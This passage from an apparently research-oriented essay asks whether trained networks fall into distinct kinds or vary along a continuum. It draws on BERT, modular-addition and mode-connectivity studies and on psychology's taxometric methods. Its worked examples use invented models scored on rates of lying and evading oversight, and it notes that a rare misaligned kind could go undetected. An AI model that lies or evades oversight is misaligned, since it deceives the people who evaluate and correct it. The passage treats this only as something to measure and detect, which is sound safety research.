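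A second kind of evidence is path dependence, where models with different histories stay different even after their training conditions become the same. In the best example, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to BERT's loss that discouraged attention to grammatically related words, and removed it at different points in training.

When the penalty applied for only the first 3,000 steps, the burst of grammatical attention came earlier and was larger than usual. The loss after 100,000 steps was also slightly lower, at 1.75 compared with 1.77, though this advantage faded with longer training. At about 6,000 steps, models under the penalty began to learn an alternative strategy. If the penalty lasted well beyond that point, the burst never came. The result was similar when Chen and colleagues trained every model for another 50,000 steps after removing the penalty, so early training had apparently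 prevented a later change.

This is much better evidence for a difference in kind than a steep curve is, but it has limits. With longer penalties, the burst came later and was weaker, until it disappeared altogether, which looks more like a matter of degree than a clean boundary. The experiment also used only three seeds per setting. No seed took the alternative route without the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces both kinds of model.

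The third sort of evidence is stable coexistence, in which both types of model persist under the same training conditions. Grokking in modular addition doesn't show this, because the memorizing networks eventually learn the general method. The settled grammar networks are better evidence, since some still follow the linear rule and others the hierarchical rule after 300,000 steps on the same data. But researchers need to check for stability while the learning rate is still high enough to change the weights, because many training schedules shrink the learning rate towards the end, which would keep almost any model from changing.

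These three properties together aren't quite enough to establish two distinct kinds. The two-weight digit networks never reverse, their outcome depends on where they started, and both types persist indefinitely. But the difference $d$ between their weights varies smoothly across seeds, and a network with $d$ near zero stays there. Two kinds in a stronger sense would also require training to push intermediate models away from the middle.

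A researcher could test this by saving many checkpoints during a transition and continuing training several times from one saved halfway through, with a different data order each time. If every copy completes the change, the halfway model was at a stage that all models pass through. If the copies stay near the middle, the behaviour is probably a matter of degree. If some complete the change, others revert, and both groups then stay where they are, that is good evidence that the training recipe has two stable outcomes with a boundary between them.

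## Do the groups work differently inside?

Networks that generalize differently might contain different mechanisms, or the same mechanisms at different strengths. Different mechanisms would make it more plausible that the networks are distinct kinds. Researchers have looked for different mechanisms in several of the networks already described, starting with the hundred BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned.

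### Where the BERT models diverge

One way to compare two networks is stitching, which joins the first layers of one to the last layers of the other. If $f_{\le l}$ stands for the first $l$ layers of one model and $g_{>l}$ for the remaining layers of another, the stitched model computes

$$g_{>l}\big(f_{\le l}(x)\big).$$

It works well only if the later layers of $g$ can use what the early layers of $f$ produce.

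Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten BERT models that scored best on the lexical-overlap part of HANS and the ten that scored worst. They stitched pairs of these models together, joining the early layers of one to the later layers of the other, and tested them on ordinary MNLI examples. When the join came early in the network, the stitched models lost almost no accuracy. When more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first model, joining a high-scoring model to a low-scoring one caused a significant loss, but pairs from the same group still lost almost none. The researchers also compared the models' internal activity statistically and again found the difference in the later layers.

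The two sets of models therefore share most of their processing and diverge near the end. Brown and colleagues could detect this with in-distribution examples alone, which is also useful. But they left out the eighty models in the middle, and any population looks like two groups when its middle is removed. If a hundred scores were spread evenly from 5% to 55%, the bottom ten would average 7.5% and the top ten 52.5%, and leaving out the rest would create a gap between them. Stitching the other eighty models would show whether the loss of accuracy grows steadily with the difference in HANS scores or jumps at some point.

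### Several strategies inside one model

The competing-subnetworks hypothesis, which researchers have used to explain grokking, would fit very well with there being two kinds of network. On this hypothesis, a network begins with several separate subnetworks, each with its own solution, and by the end of training one of them determines the network's output. The hypothesis predicts that the subnetworks share few parts. It also predicts that a network's effective size, the size of the smallest subnetwork that performs about as well as the whole, should shrink when the network starts to generalize, because a compact rule replaces many memorized answers.

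Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested both predictions on BERT in *The Heuristic Core*. They fine-tuned a model on MNLI, then searched for subnetworks by removing attention heads while keeping the outputs as close as possible to the full model's. They ran this search with 12 random seeds, starting from the same trained model each time.

With half the components removed, every subnetwork stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but accuracy on HANS sentences like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The full model scored 33.0% on these sentences. The subnetwork that scored 50.2% got only 19.5% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, while another got 41.4% on the swaps and 18.0% on the "if" sentences. A single model can contain a range of generalization behaviour much like the one McCoy and colleagues found across a hundred models.

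Neither prediction of the hypothesis held. Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including much smaller ones that had 70% of their components removed and failed almost all the diagnostic pairs. Random removal would have left almost no heads in common. The model's effective size also rose when it began to generalize. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine shared heads the heuristic core, because several do simple things such as matching words that occur in both sentences.

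Removing three of the core's heads from the full model cut accuracy on HANS examples with swapped subjects and objects from 86.7% to 3.6%, while accuracy on MNLI fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. If the core served only the shortcut, removing it should have improved accuracy on HANS. The heads that handle word order evidently depend on the heads that match words.

This suggests that heuristic and generalizing models could differ in the relative strength of parts they share. Suppose the word-matching heads add one unit of evidence for entailment, other heads subtract $c$ units when the word order is wrong, and the model answers "entailment" if $1-c$ is positive. A model with $c = 0.9$ gets every swap wrong and a model with $c = 1.1$ gets every swap right, though they have the same parts and differ only slightly in the strength of one. The stitching results fit this explanation, since the three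 heads whose removal did the most damage are all in early layers, which Brown and colleagues could exchange between good and bad models with almost no loss in performance.

Applying results from one model's subnetworks to separately trained models is still an extrapolation, since removing parts can create networks that training would never produce. Seeds with identical components could also still form two groups, if training pushed $c$ away from 1 in both directions. But within the one model, accuracy on the diagnostic pairs fell fairly smoothly as Bhaskar and colleagues removed more parts, which suggests differences of degree rather than two kinds.

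They found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warned that models with seven billion weights or more might generalize in another way.

### One rule, different machinery

Networks in the same behavioural group can also differ inside. Li and colleagues examined the attention heads of the networks they had trained on strings of parentheses. A string breaks the nesting rule at every position where more parentheses have closed than opened. Some heads, which they call violation-detecting, attend most to those positions. Others, called sign-matching, do so only if the string has more closing than opening parentheses overall, and otherwise attend to the positions that obey the rule.

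Networks that showed either type of head on ordinary strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the diagnostic strings, so the internal patterns helped to predict behaviour on unfamiliar data. To test whether the heads caused that behaviour, Li and colleagues forced all of a network's heads to attend equally to every earlier symbol. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. Networks with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so those attention patterns had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule. Yet 81% of the networks with a head that tracked nesting had only the sign-matching type.

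This complicates Li and colleagues' claim that rule-following is categorical. Even if "follows the nesting rule" is a good category of behaviour, the networks in it don't share one mechanism. The intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested only those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

More recent comparisons across seeds have found internal differences between networks with almost identical scores. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of ones so far in a sequence is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then copied the activity of selected units from a network's run on one input into its run on another, and checked whether the output changed to match. They defined a network's circuit size as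 the smallest number of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

The cutoff helps create what may look like three kinds of network. A network has a circuit size of two if its best pair of units works 91% of the time, but at least three if that pair works 89% of the time. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem and found its effects in language models too. Five models the size of the smallest GPT-2, differing only in seed, all needed two attention heads at one cutoff, but some needed three when the cutoff was 95%. In one model, the number of heads needed went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed.

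Other work avoids whole-number categories but has too few seeds to show groups. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) examines how models resolve conflicting statements in their input, with three seeds in each of 25 training settings. Intervening on each model gave it a score between 0 and 1 for which way it leaned. In 13 settings, the three seeds' scores differed by more than 0.3, and the differences in the most variable settings didn't shrink with further training. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then the same training for 10,000 updates. Their accuracies ended 0.25 points apart on average, but a measurable internal difference remained. Both results show that networks with similar accuracy can have lasting differences, but neither shows that those differences divide networks into kinds.

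### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition has become the standard example of a task that networks can solve by two different mechanisms. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed seemed to add numbers by adding angles, as on a clock face. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this algorithm the Clock and described another, the Pizza, which instead averages the two numbers' positions on the circle.

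On an ordinary 12-hour dial, the point midway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2. The point midway between 7 and 9 lies towards 8, on the same line through the centre. Both pairs add up to 4 on the dial, since 7 + 9 is 16, or 4 past 12. The Pizza network therefore only has to identify the line. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre even when their sums differ. For example, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10.

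This weakness appears in the network's scores. For a candidate answer $c$, the Clock's score at one frequency is $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, as before. The Pizza's score is

$$\left|\cos\!\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\right|\cos\!\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are equal and 0 when they are opposite each other on the circle. To compensate, a Pizza network combines several circles with different spacings. One such network got 32.8% of its answers right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three.

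"The Clock and the Pizza" measures how much a network's confidence in the right answer depends on the difference $a-b$. On a scale where 0 means confidence depends only on the difference, a typical Pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical Clock network 0.85. The paper also compares networks trained with different amounts of attention. The Pizza dominated at low settings, where every input received nearly equal weight, and the Clock dominated at high settings, where the network could vary the weights freely.

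The switch between the two was fairly sharp, but Zhong and colleagues think some networks lie between them, using the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others. They varied the amount of attention and the width of the network as well as the seed, so the two clusters don't show that one training recipe produces two kinds. The clusters also cover only a minority of the networks, because the main plots include only those that arrange the numbers in circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy did so, and no more than 12% of the deeper ones. The rest used lines or more complicated curves.

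Researchers also dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are two mechanisms at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They grouped the neurons in the first layer after the attention step by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points formed the disc produced by adding the positions of $a$ and $b$, as the Pizza does. They conclude that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. If so, the usual account of Nanda and colleagues' network also needs correcting.

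Their evidence for a shared representation is strong, but the output patterns that Zhong and colleagues measured still differ. The two networks may use the same method but differ in how strongly their answers depend on $a-b$. In that case, the best-known example of two mechanisms would be another difference of degree.

Researchers can also mistake two descriptions of one mechanism for two mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 75 circuits for copying sequences, found in five Pythia models using texts that differed in word frequency. The circuits contained different connections but did the same computation, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. Even repeated searches on the same sort of text returned different circuits.

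The opposite mistake is to force a mixture into one category. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines a three-layer transformer in which three circuits compete to solve a task, and which one dominates depends on the initial weights. To identify the dominant circuit, the researchers kept only one circuit at a time and chose the one that gave the lowest loss. They applied this test to several thousand seeds, far more than most studies use, but it assigns each network to a single circuit even if two contribute to the solution.

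### Barriers between models that use different features

Juneja and colleagues found barriers between BERT models that generalized differently, but they couldn't control what each model had learned. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, controlled this through the training data. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 picture, whose position indicated the label. A network trained on these pictures could rely on the box, while one trained on the originals had to use the object. They then tested both networks on pictures with the box removed, with the box moved at random, or with the box kept and the picture behind it replaced.

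They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their losses unaffected. When they blended a box model and an object model along a straight line, the loss rose in the middle, even after they had reordered the neurons of one model to match the other. But they could avoid the rise by following a curve:

$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\theta_{12}+t^2\theta_2.$$

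Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two models, and $\theta_{12}$ is a third set of weights, trained to keep the loss low along the path. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models have no straight low-loss path between them, even after allowing for symmetries, the models must rely on different features. They prove this only for a simplified case with one hidden layer.

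Fine-tuning gave them further evidence. When they fine-tuned box models on pictures without boxes at a low learning rate, the new model usually stayed connected to the old one by a straight low-loss path and still relied on the box. A high learning rate produced a barrier between the two models, and the new model stopped relying on the box. They then designed a method to create a barrier. In one test, they replaced the picture but kept the box, and an ordinary fine-tuned model still gave the box's label 83.4% of the time. With the new method, the figure was 8.75%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten labels. However, the method also trains the network to represent pictures with and without boxes alike, so the drop can't be attributed to the barrier alone.

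These experiments are good evidence that barriers are associated with reliance on different features. They don't show that seeds fall into two groups, because the box and object models had different training data. "Mechanism" here means only how a model responds to altered inputs, so a network that reads the first digit of a number and one that gets the same answer by counting 7s would be mechanistically similar.

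### Is a basin a kind?

If models in different basins rely on different features, one could argue that each basin is a natural category, with the barrier as its boundary. The BERT groups would then be two taxa even though their scores overlap.

The number of basins depends on which paths one allows. The loss rises along a straight line between a box model and an object model, but it stays low along some curves. Lubana and colleagues also argue that, in a large enough network, some continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions. If every such path counted, all the models would belong to one kind. Straight lines are reasonable for studying what happens when researchers average two models, but training doesn't follow straight lines.

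Symmetries, such as the order of the neurons, cause the opposite problem, because they can put a barrier between models that work in exactly the same way. Researchers can correct for the order by matching neurons, as Lubana and colleagues did. Brown and colleagues cite evidence that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights don't differ in this way. For separately initialized transformers, though, reordering isn't enough. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), the internal coordinates of Pythia-70m models with different seeds differ by what looks like a random rotation, although the models behave much the same.

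Basins may also depend on how long pretraining lasted. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, an Alignment Forum post, suggests that fine-tuned models end up in separate basins when pretraining stops well short of convergence, the point where more training brings little improvement. The post contrasts BERT with RoBERTa and T5, which were pretrained for much longer. It is self-described speculation, written in about two hours. In a study it cites, later RoBERTa checkpoints were more likely to produce connected models, which offers some support, but that study trained only one pair of models per experiment.

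Even a real barrier between two different solutions doesn't have to mark a boundary between kinds. Consider a network with two weights and the loss

$$L=(w_1^2+w_2^2-1)^2.$$

Every point on the circle of radius 1 is a perfect solution. A straight line between opposite points crosses a high barrier at the centre, where the loss is 1. On a straight line between points 10 degrees apart, the loss never rises above 0.00006. One can go all the way round the circle without raising the loss or crossing a boundary, so a researcher who compared only opposite points would mistakenly see two separate solutions.

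If A is the same kind as B, and B is the same kind as C, then A and C are the same kind. Low barriers don't follow that rule, because neighbouring points on the circle can have almost no barrier between them while opposite points have a large one. So a barrier is good evidence that two training runs found distinct solutions, especially if the models also behave differently, but it can't show whether other runs would land in between. The barrier between opposite points on the circle would be the same whether the seeds bunched at those two points or spread evenly around it.

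## Does a two-peaked distribution show that there are two kinds?

A barrier between two models doesn't show where other runs would land, so an obvious next step is to train and score many models and see whether the scores have two peaks. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether two peaks imply two groups, because they usually have plenty of scores but can't directly observe what produces them. Scores from two groups can blend into a single peak, and two peaks can also appear when there is only one group.

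### Two groups with one peak

Suppose that a population consists of two groups of equal size, and that the scores in each follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the group means are $-m$ and $m$, the combined scores have the density

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big(e^{-(x-m)^2/2\sigma^2}+e^{-(x+m)^2/2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The curve is symmetrical, so it is level at $x=0$, halfway between the means. Its curvature there has the same sign as $m^2-\sigma^2$. If $m$ is smaller than $\sigma$, the curve bends downwards and the midpoint is the only peak. A trough appears only if $m$ is larger than $\sigma$, so the group means have to be more than two standard deviations apart.

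Two groups can differ a good deal without producing two peaks. When their means are two standard deviations apart, 84% of each group lies on its own side of the midpoint, yet the combined scores have a single, flat-topped peak. At 2.5 standard deviations there are two peaks, but the trough between them is only 13% lower than the peaks, so a histogram of a hundred scores could easily fail to show it.

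Groups of unequal size are even harder to see. If one group makes up only 10% of the population, its mean has to be about 3.3 standard deviations from the other group's mean before a second peak appears. If the means are closer than that, the small group only lengthens one tail. A rare kind of misaligned model could therefore exist without producing a second peak.

### One group with two peaks

For the opposite case, suppose that an underlying quantity $s$ varies across models in a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a model shows some behaviour with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The same logistic curve produced two peaks among the pooled checkpoints of one run, where $s$ varied over time.

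Because the curve is steepest in the middle, models there spread out along the scale of scores, while those at the ends crowd together. The crowding has to outweigh the bell curve's own concentration of cases in the middle. Near the midpoint, the logarithm of the density of scores is approximately

$$\text{constant}-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{s^2}{4}.$$

The second term comes from the bell curve and the third from the crowding. The midpoint is a trough when $1/4$ is greater than $1/(2\sigma^2)$, so the scores have two peaks when $\sigma$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

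With $\sigma=5$, about 33% of the models score below 10%, another 33% score above 90%, and the remaining third are spread over the 80 points in between. The histogram appears to show two groups, but the underlying quantity has only one peak, which falls where the histogram is lowest.

The number of peaks depends on the scale as well as the population. In this example, the two peaks would disappear if we plotted the log odds of the behaviour, which equal $s$. Stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others can give any continuous variable any number of peaks without changing the order of the cases. Ruscio and Ruscio (2008), in *Categories and Dimensions*, warn that psychologists often choose between categories and dimensions out of preference or because of their discipline's measurement traditions, and so create spurious ones. AI researchers traditionally report the percentage of prompts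 on which a model did something.

Changing to log odds is a useful check, but it is often awkward. A model that gave no harmful answers to 100 prompts has an estimated rate of 0, so its estimated log odds are minus infinity. The check works best when researchers can read the model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers.

### Thresholds in the measurement and in the system

A good reply to the second example is that if a smooth quantity can create a taxon by crossing a threshold, the models with high scores may form one. Ruscio and Wang point out that threshold effects can produce real categories, such as a disorder that appears only when a genetic predisposition and a stressful environment together push someone over a threshold.

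As with the digit networks, the answer depends on whether the threshold is in the system or only in the measurement. Waldman and Lilienfeld (2001), in *Applications of Taxometric Methods to Problems of Comorbidity*, give fragile X syndrome as an example of a threshold in the system. This genetic disease comes from extra repeats of a short stretch of DNA. The number of repeats varies from person to person, but the full disease appears only above a certain number. That threshold is part of how the disease works, whatever test a doctor uses. In the logistic example, by contrast, the steep part of the curve is in the conversion from $s$ to a score.

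Even fragile X has borderline cases. Some researchers have found mild impairment in people whose number of repeats is high but below the threshold, though others have questioned this. Waldman and Lilienfeld call the problem "fuzzy taxonicity" and worry that such cases could mislead a statistical test even though the disease is a real category.

Selecting cases by a threshold can also make a continuum look like separate groups. Professional basketball players and prison inmates look like distinct groups partly because an institution admitted people who were far enough along some continuous dimension. Psychologists call these groups institutional pseudo-taxa. A researcher could create one by comparing the models that a developer released with those that failed its safety tests. Brown and colleagues ran the same risk when they compared only the best and worst BERT models.

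Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2016), in *Kinds versus continua*, review statistical approaches to the whole question, including some from the theory of dynamical systems, which describes how a system changes over time. A standard equation from that theory shows what a threshold in the system can do:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=a+bx-x^3.$$

Let $x$ be how far a network leans towards one of two rules. Let $a$ be a steady push from the training data, and let $b$ be how strongly an existing lean reinforces itself. The network settles where the right-hand side is zero.

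If $b=-3$, every value of $a$ has one resting point. As $a$ goes from −2 to 2, that point moves smoothly from about −0.6 to 0.6, so networks that receive slightly different pushes end up slightly different. If $b=3$, any resting point between −1 and 1 is unstable, so the slightest disturbance would move a network away from it. If $x$ starts low and $a$ slowly rises, the lean stays negative until $a$ passes 2, and then jumps from −1 to 2. If $a$ then falls, the lean stays positive until $a$ passes −2, and then drops from 1 to −2. For any push between −2 and 2, there are two stable outcomes, and which one a network reaches depends on its history.

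A population in which $b$ varies would contain both sorts of case. This is what Borsboom and colleagues mean when they write that, on such accounts, a construct may be continuous for some individuals and categorical for others. They conclude that kinds and continua are neither mutually exclusive nor the only possibilities. De Boeck and colleagues take a related view, treating being category-like as a matter of degree. Both positions fit the grammar experiments fairly well, since the diversity of the training data affected whether networks committed to a rule at all.

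If the threshold is in the measurement, a better scale removes the two peaks, but if it is in the system, no smooth change of scale can fill the gap between them. Borsboom and colleagues recommend following individuals over time and intervening experimentally. Both are much easier with neural networks than with people, because researchers can retrain copies of a saved checkpoint.

### The dip test

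Even the modest claim that a set of scores has two peaks needs a test, because a small sample from a single-peaked population can look lumpy. The usual choice is the dip test, which the statisticians J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985. It uses the cumulative curve $F(x)$, the share of scores at or below $x$. When a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the distance from the observed curve to the nearest curve $G$ with that shape:

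$$D=\min_{G}\,\max_x\,\lvert F(x)-G(x)\rvert.$$

Suppose that half the models score 0 and half score 100. The observed cumulative curve jumps from 0 to 0.5 at a score of 0, stays level, and jumps to 1 at a score of 100. One single-peaked approximation is an even spread from −50 to 150, whose cumulative curve passes through 0.25 at a score of 0 and 0.75 at a score of 100. It is never more than 0.25 from the observed curve, and no single-peaked curve comes closer. The dip is therefore 0.25, the highest value it can take.

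Researchers judge whether a dip is too large to be chance by drawing many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution and counting how often the dip is at least as large. They use a uniform distribution because, among single-peaked distributions, it comes closest to having two peaks. When each sample has 100 scores, fewer than one in twenty has a dip above 0.05.

The test can wrongly reject a single peak when each score comes from only a few prompts, because it assumes that scores can take any value. If 1,000 models each answer ten prompts, only eleven scores are possible. Even if the models are spread evenly over those eleven scores, the dip is about 0.045, roughly three times the threshold for rejecting a single peak in a sample that large.

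A more basic limitation is that the dip test concerns only the shape of the score distribution, so it can't show whether there are two kinds of model. Given enough models from the logistic example with $\sigma=5$, it would correctly detect more than one peak. Given two groups whose means are 1.5 standard deviations apart, it would find no evidence against a single peak, because their combined distribution has only one.

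### Why Meehl used several indicators

Other familiar statistics do no better. Waldman and Lilienfeld point out that even a large difference between the average scores of two diagnostic groups may reflect only a large difference along a dimension. Cluster analysis will usually return categories whatever the underlying structure, as it did for the RoBERTa models, and factor analysis will likewise return dimensions. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* notes that many models with continuous variables have statistically equivalent categorical alternatives, so comparing how well the two fit the data can't always decide between them.

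Paul Meehl suspected that vulnerability to schizophrenia was a true category, which he called schizotypy. He wanted methods that could either support or contradict this, and from the 1960s he and his colleagues developed them and circulated them in technical reports.

Meehl's idea was to look at how several indicators correlate. Suppose researchers measure how often each model lies and how often it tries to evade oversight. If the models are all of one kind, the differences on either indicator may be mostly noise, so a model's score on one would do little to predict its score on the other. Mixing two kinds makes the indicators correlate, because a model that scores high on one is more likely to belong to the misaligned kind, and so more likely to score high on the other.

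Covariance measures how far two indicators go together. It is the average, over all cases, of the product of each case's distances from the two means. If indicators $y$ and $z$ are unrelated within each kind, their covariance in a mixture is

$$\mathrm{cov}(y,z)=p(1-p)\,\Delta_y\,\Delta_z,$$

where $p$ is the share of cases that belong to the taxon, and $\Delta_y$ and $\Delta_z$ are the differences between the two kinds' averages. The covariance is zero when all the cases are of one kind and greatest when $p$ is one half. A single dimension gives no reason to expect this rise and fall.

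### MAMBAC

The simplest of Meehl's procedures, MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"), needs only two indicators. The researcher sorts the cases by one indicator, cuts the list at some point, and subtracts the second indicator's average below the cut from its average above the cut. They then move the cut along the list and plot the difference at each position.

If ten models sorted by how often they lie are of two kinds, the first five might evade oversight 20% of the time and the last five 80%. Cutting the list after the fifth model gives a difference in average evasion rate of 80 − 20 = 60 points. Cutting it after the second puts three of the 20% models in the upper group, which lowers that group's average to 57.5% and the difference to 37.5 points. Cutting it after the eighth also gives 37.5. The curve therefore peaks at the cut that separates the two kinds.

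If the indicators follow one dimension with a bell-shaped distribution, the curve is lowest in the middle instead. When the two indicators agree perfectly, a cut at the average gives a difference of 1.6 standard deviations, and a cut 1.5 standard deviations away gives 2.1. Weaker agreement lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The averages become unreliable when only a few cases lie beyond the cut, so Ruscio and Wang's program leaves at least 25 cases at each end by default.

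### MAXCOV on twelve invented models

MAXCOV (maximum covariance) needs three indicators. The researcher sorts the cases by one indicator, divides the sorted list into slices, and calculates the covariance of the other two within each slice. A plot of these covariances should have a peak if there are two kinds and be roughly flat if there is one dimension. The researcher then repeats the procedure, sorting by each of the other indicators in turn.

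The table shows two invented sets of twelve models, each sorted by how often the models give harmful advice. Each pair of numbers gives one model's rates of lying and of evading oversight, in per cent.

| Slice by harmful advice | First set | Covariance | Second set | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest four | (10, 10), (10, 20), (20, 10), (20, 20) | 0 | (5, 10), (10, 5), (20, 25), (25, 20) | 50 |
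| Middle four | (15, 10), (15, 20), (65, 60), (65, 70) | 625 | (30, 35), (35, 30), (45, 50), (50, 45) | 50 |
| Highest four | (60, 60), (60, 70), (70, 60), (70, 70) | 0 | (55, 60), (60, 55), (70, 75), (75, 70) | 50 |

In the middle slice of the first set, both averages are 40. The four models differ from those averages by (−25, −30), (−25, −20), (25, 20) and (25, 30). The products are 750, 500, 500 and 750, and their average, the covariance, is 625. Each kind makes up half the slice, and the kinds' averages differ by 50 points on both indicators, so the formula also gives $0.5\times0.5\times50\times50=625$.

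In both sets, the slices average 15, 40 and 65 on each indicator. A plot of only those averages would show lying and evasion rising steadily with harmful advice in both sets, so it could not be used to tell them apart. The covariances differ because the middle slice of the first set contains two quite different sorts of model, while the models in the middle slice of the second set are all fairly close to the middle.

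Meehl could also use the peak to estimate the size of the taxon. A peak of 625, where $p$ is one half, implies that $\Delta_y\Delta_z$ is 2,500. If another slice had a covariance of 400, then $p(1-p)$ would be 0.16, and the taxon would make up either 20% or 80% of that slice, depending on which side of the peak the slice lay. Averaging the taxon's share across all slices, weighted by the number of cases in each, gives the base rate.

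Real data are never this tidy, and psychologists use far more cases. Many now prefer a version called MAXEIG. Its neighbouring slices overlap, typically by 90%, and it uses a single number to summarize the covariances among any number of indicators. When only two indicators are left after sorting, that number is the size of their covariance. Ruscio and Wang say that MAXCOV and MAXEIG give such similar results that agreement between them shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

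Both depend on indicators that are nearly unrelated within each kind. Two nearly identical lists of prompts would give strongly related scores in every slice, whether or not the models fell into distinct kinds. Indicators of misalignment would need to differ as much as possible while still measuring the same thing, which is hard to arrange.

### Comparing real data with simulated data

MAXCOV can also wrongly indicate two kinds when the scale has a floor and a ceiling. Suppose that two indicators are both exact logistic functions of the same underlying quantity $s$. Among models whose $s$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the covariance of the two scores, in percentage points, is about 190. Among models with $s$ between 5 and 7, it is about 0.03, since all of them score almost 100%. The plot has a tall peak in the middle, as it would with two kinds, although there is only one dimension.

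Early taxometric researchers had little protection against this sort of mistake. They compared their plots by eye with model plots made from artificial data with bell-shaped distributions, but real psychological data rarely have that shape. In 2001, Waldman and Lilienfeld were still asking whether lopsided distributions could lead to false taxa.

Ruscio and two colleagues introduced a better comparison in 2007. A computer generates two large artificial populations, one with two groups and one whose members differ only along continuous dimensions. Both match the real data's main features, including the distribution of each indicator and the correlations between indicators. The researcher draws many samples from each population and analyses them the same way as the real data. This gives a typical curve for each structure, and the researcher can see which one the real curve resembles more.

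The comparison curve fit index turns that judgement into a number. If $d_{\text{dim}}$ is the typical distance between the real curve and the dimensional curve, and $d_{\text{cat}}$ is the distance between the real curve and the categorical one, then

$$\mathrm{CCFI}=\frac{d_{\text{dim}}}{d_{\text{dim}}+d_{\text{cat}}}.$$

A real curve that lies 6 units from the dimensional curve and 2 from the categorical one has an index of $6/(6+2)=0.75$. An index near 1 is evidence for two groups, and an index near 0 is evidence for a dimension. Researchers usually treat values between 0.45 and 0.55 as ambiguous, though Ruscio and Wang note that widening this range to 0.40–0.60 eliminates most errors.

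This solves much of the problem with floors and ceilings. If every indicator has two peaks because its scale is squashed at the ends, the dimensional population will have the same two peaks, and its MAXCOV curve will also rise in the middle. A peak in the real data's curve is then evidence for a taxon only if that curve fits the categorical population's curve better than the dimensional one's.

Researchers also average the index over several procedures. One of them, L-Mode, combines all the indicators into one score by factor analysis and does treat two peaks in that score's distribution as evidence of groups. Here too, the comparison data show how often a population with no groups would produce the same result. To estimate how common a taxon is, Ruscio and Wang's program repeats the comparison with up to 39 categorical populations, in which the taxon's share ranges from 2.5% to 97.5%, and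 looks for the share that gives the highest index.

The index only measures which of two structures fits better. *Probing the overarching continuum theory*, a study of children with autism or ADHD, repeats Borsboom and colleagues' complaint that such procedures treat evidence for one answer as evidence against the other and leave no room for hybrids. A population that followed the equation $dx/dt=a+bx-x^3$ with varying $b$ would still receive a number between 0 and 1. Simulation doesn't remove the problem of selection either, because if a researcher has already discarded the middle of a continuum, a two-group model may really fit the remaining cases better. Waldman and Lilienfeld knew of only one attempt to separate true taxa from institutional ones. It used cluster analysis, and no version of it did so reliably.

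### How the early findings held up

Taxometric findings favoured a taxon much less often when researchers used the better comparison. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) collected 502 findings from 279 articles, on subjects from depression to religious fundamentalism. Of the 317 findings with a fit index, 240 favoured a dimension, 53 (16.7%) favoured a taxon and 24 were ambiguous. Among the 185 findings without the index, 57.8% favoured a taxon.

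Part of that gap may be because researchers studied different subjects before and after the index came into use. Haslam and colleagues allowed for this by comparing findings within 17 broad areas, and the effect was still large. They reported that studies with the index were 4.88 times as likely to find a dimension. That figure only makes sense as a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, because at least 29% of the findings without the index were already dimensional, and 4.88 times 29% is more than 100%.

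Schizotypy, the category Meehl built the method to find, is the most striking case. Of the 33 findings that didn't use the index, 29 supported a taxon, compared with only one of the 11 that did use it. Haslam and colleagues think it prudent to treat schizotypy as a dimension.

The new method might be biased the other way. Haslam and colleagues cite simulation studies in which the average index over several procedures classified 99.4% of artificial data sets correctly, but Ruscio, who helped to invent the index, is an author of all the studies they cite for its accuracy. They also considered whether the newer studies were missing rare taxa. If so, larger samples should have found more of them, but larger samples gave slightly more dimensional results. Disorders are far more common in samples of patients, yet these had nearly the same average index (0.401) as samples of the general public (0.410).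 These checks make a strong bias against rare taxa unlikely in this literature, though they would be less reassuring about a study of a few dozen networks.

Haslam and colleagues also checked whether sample selection affected the index. They marked the studies that had combined two distinct samples and those that had kept only two subgroups of one sample. Neither practice had a clear effect, but dropping the rest of the sample was marginally associated with more taxon-like values, as one would expect.

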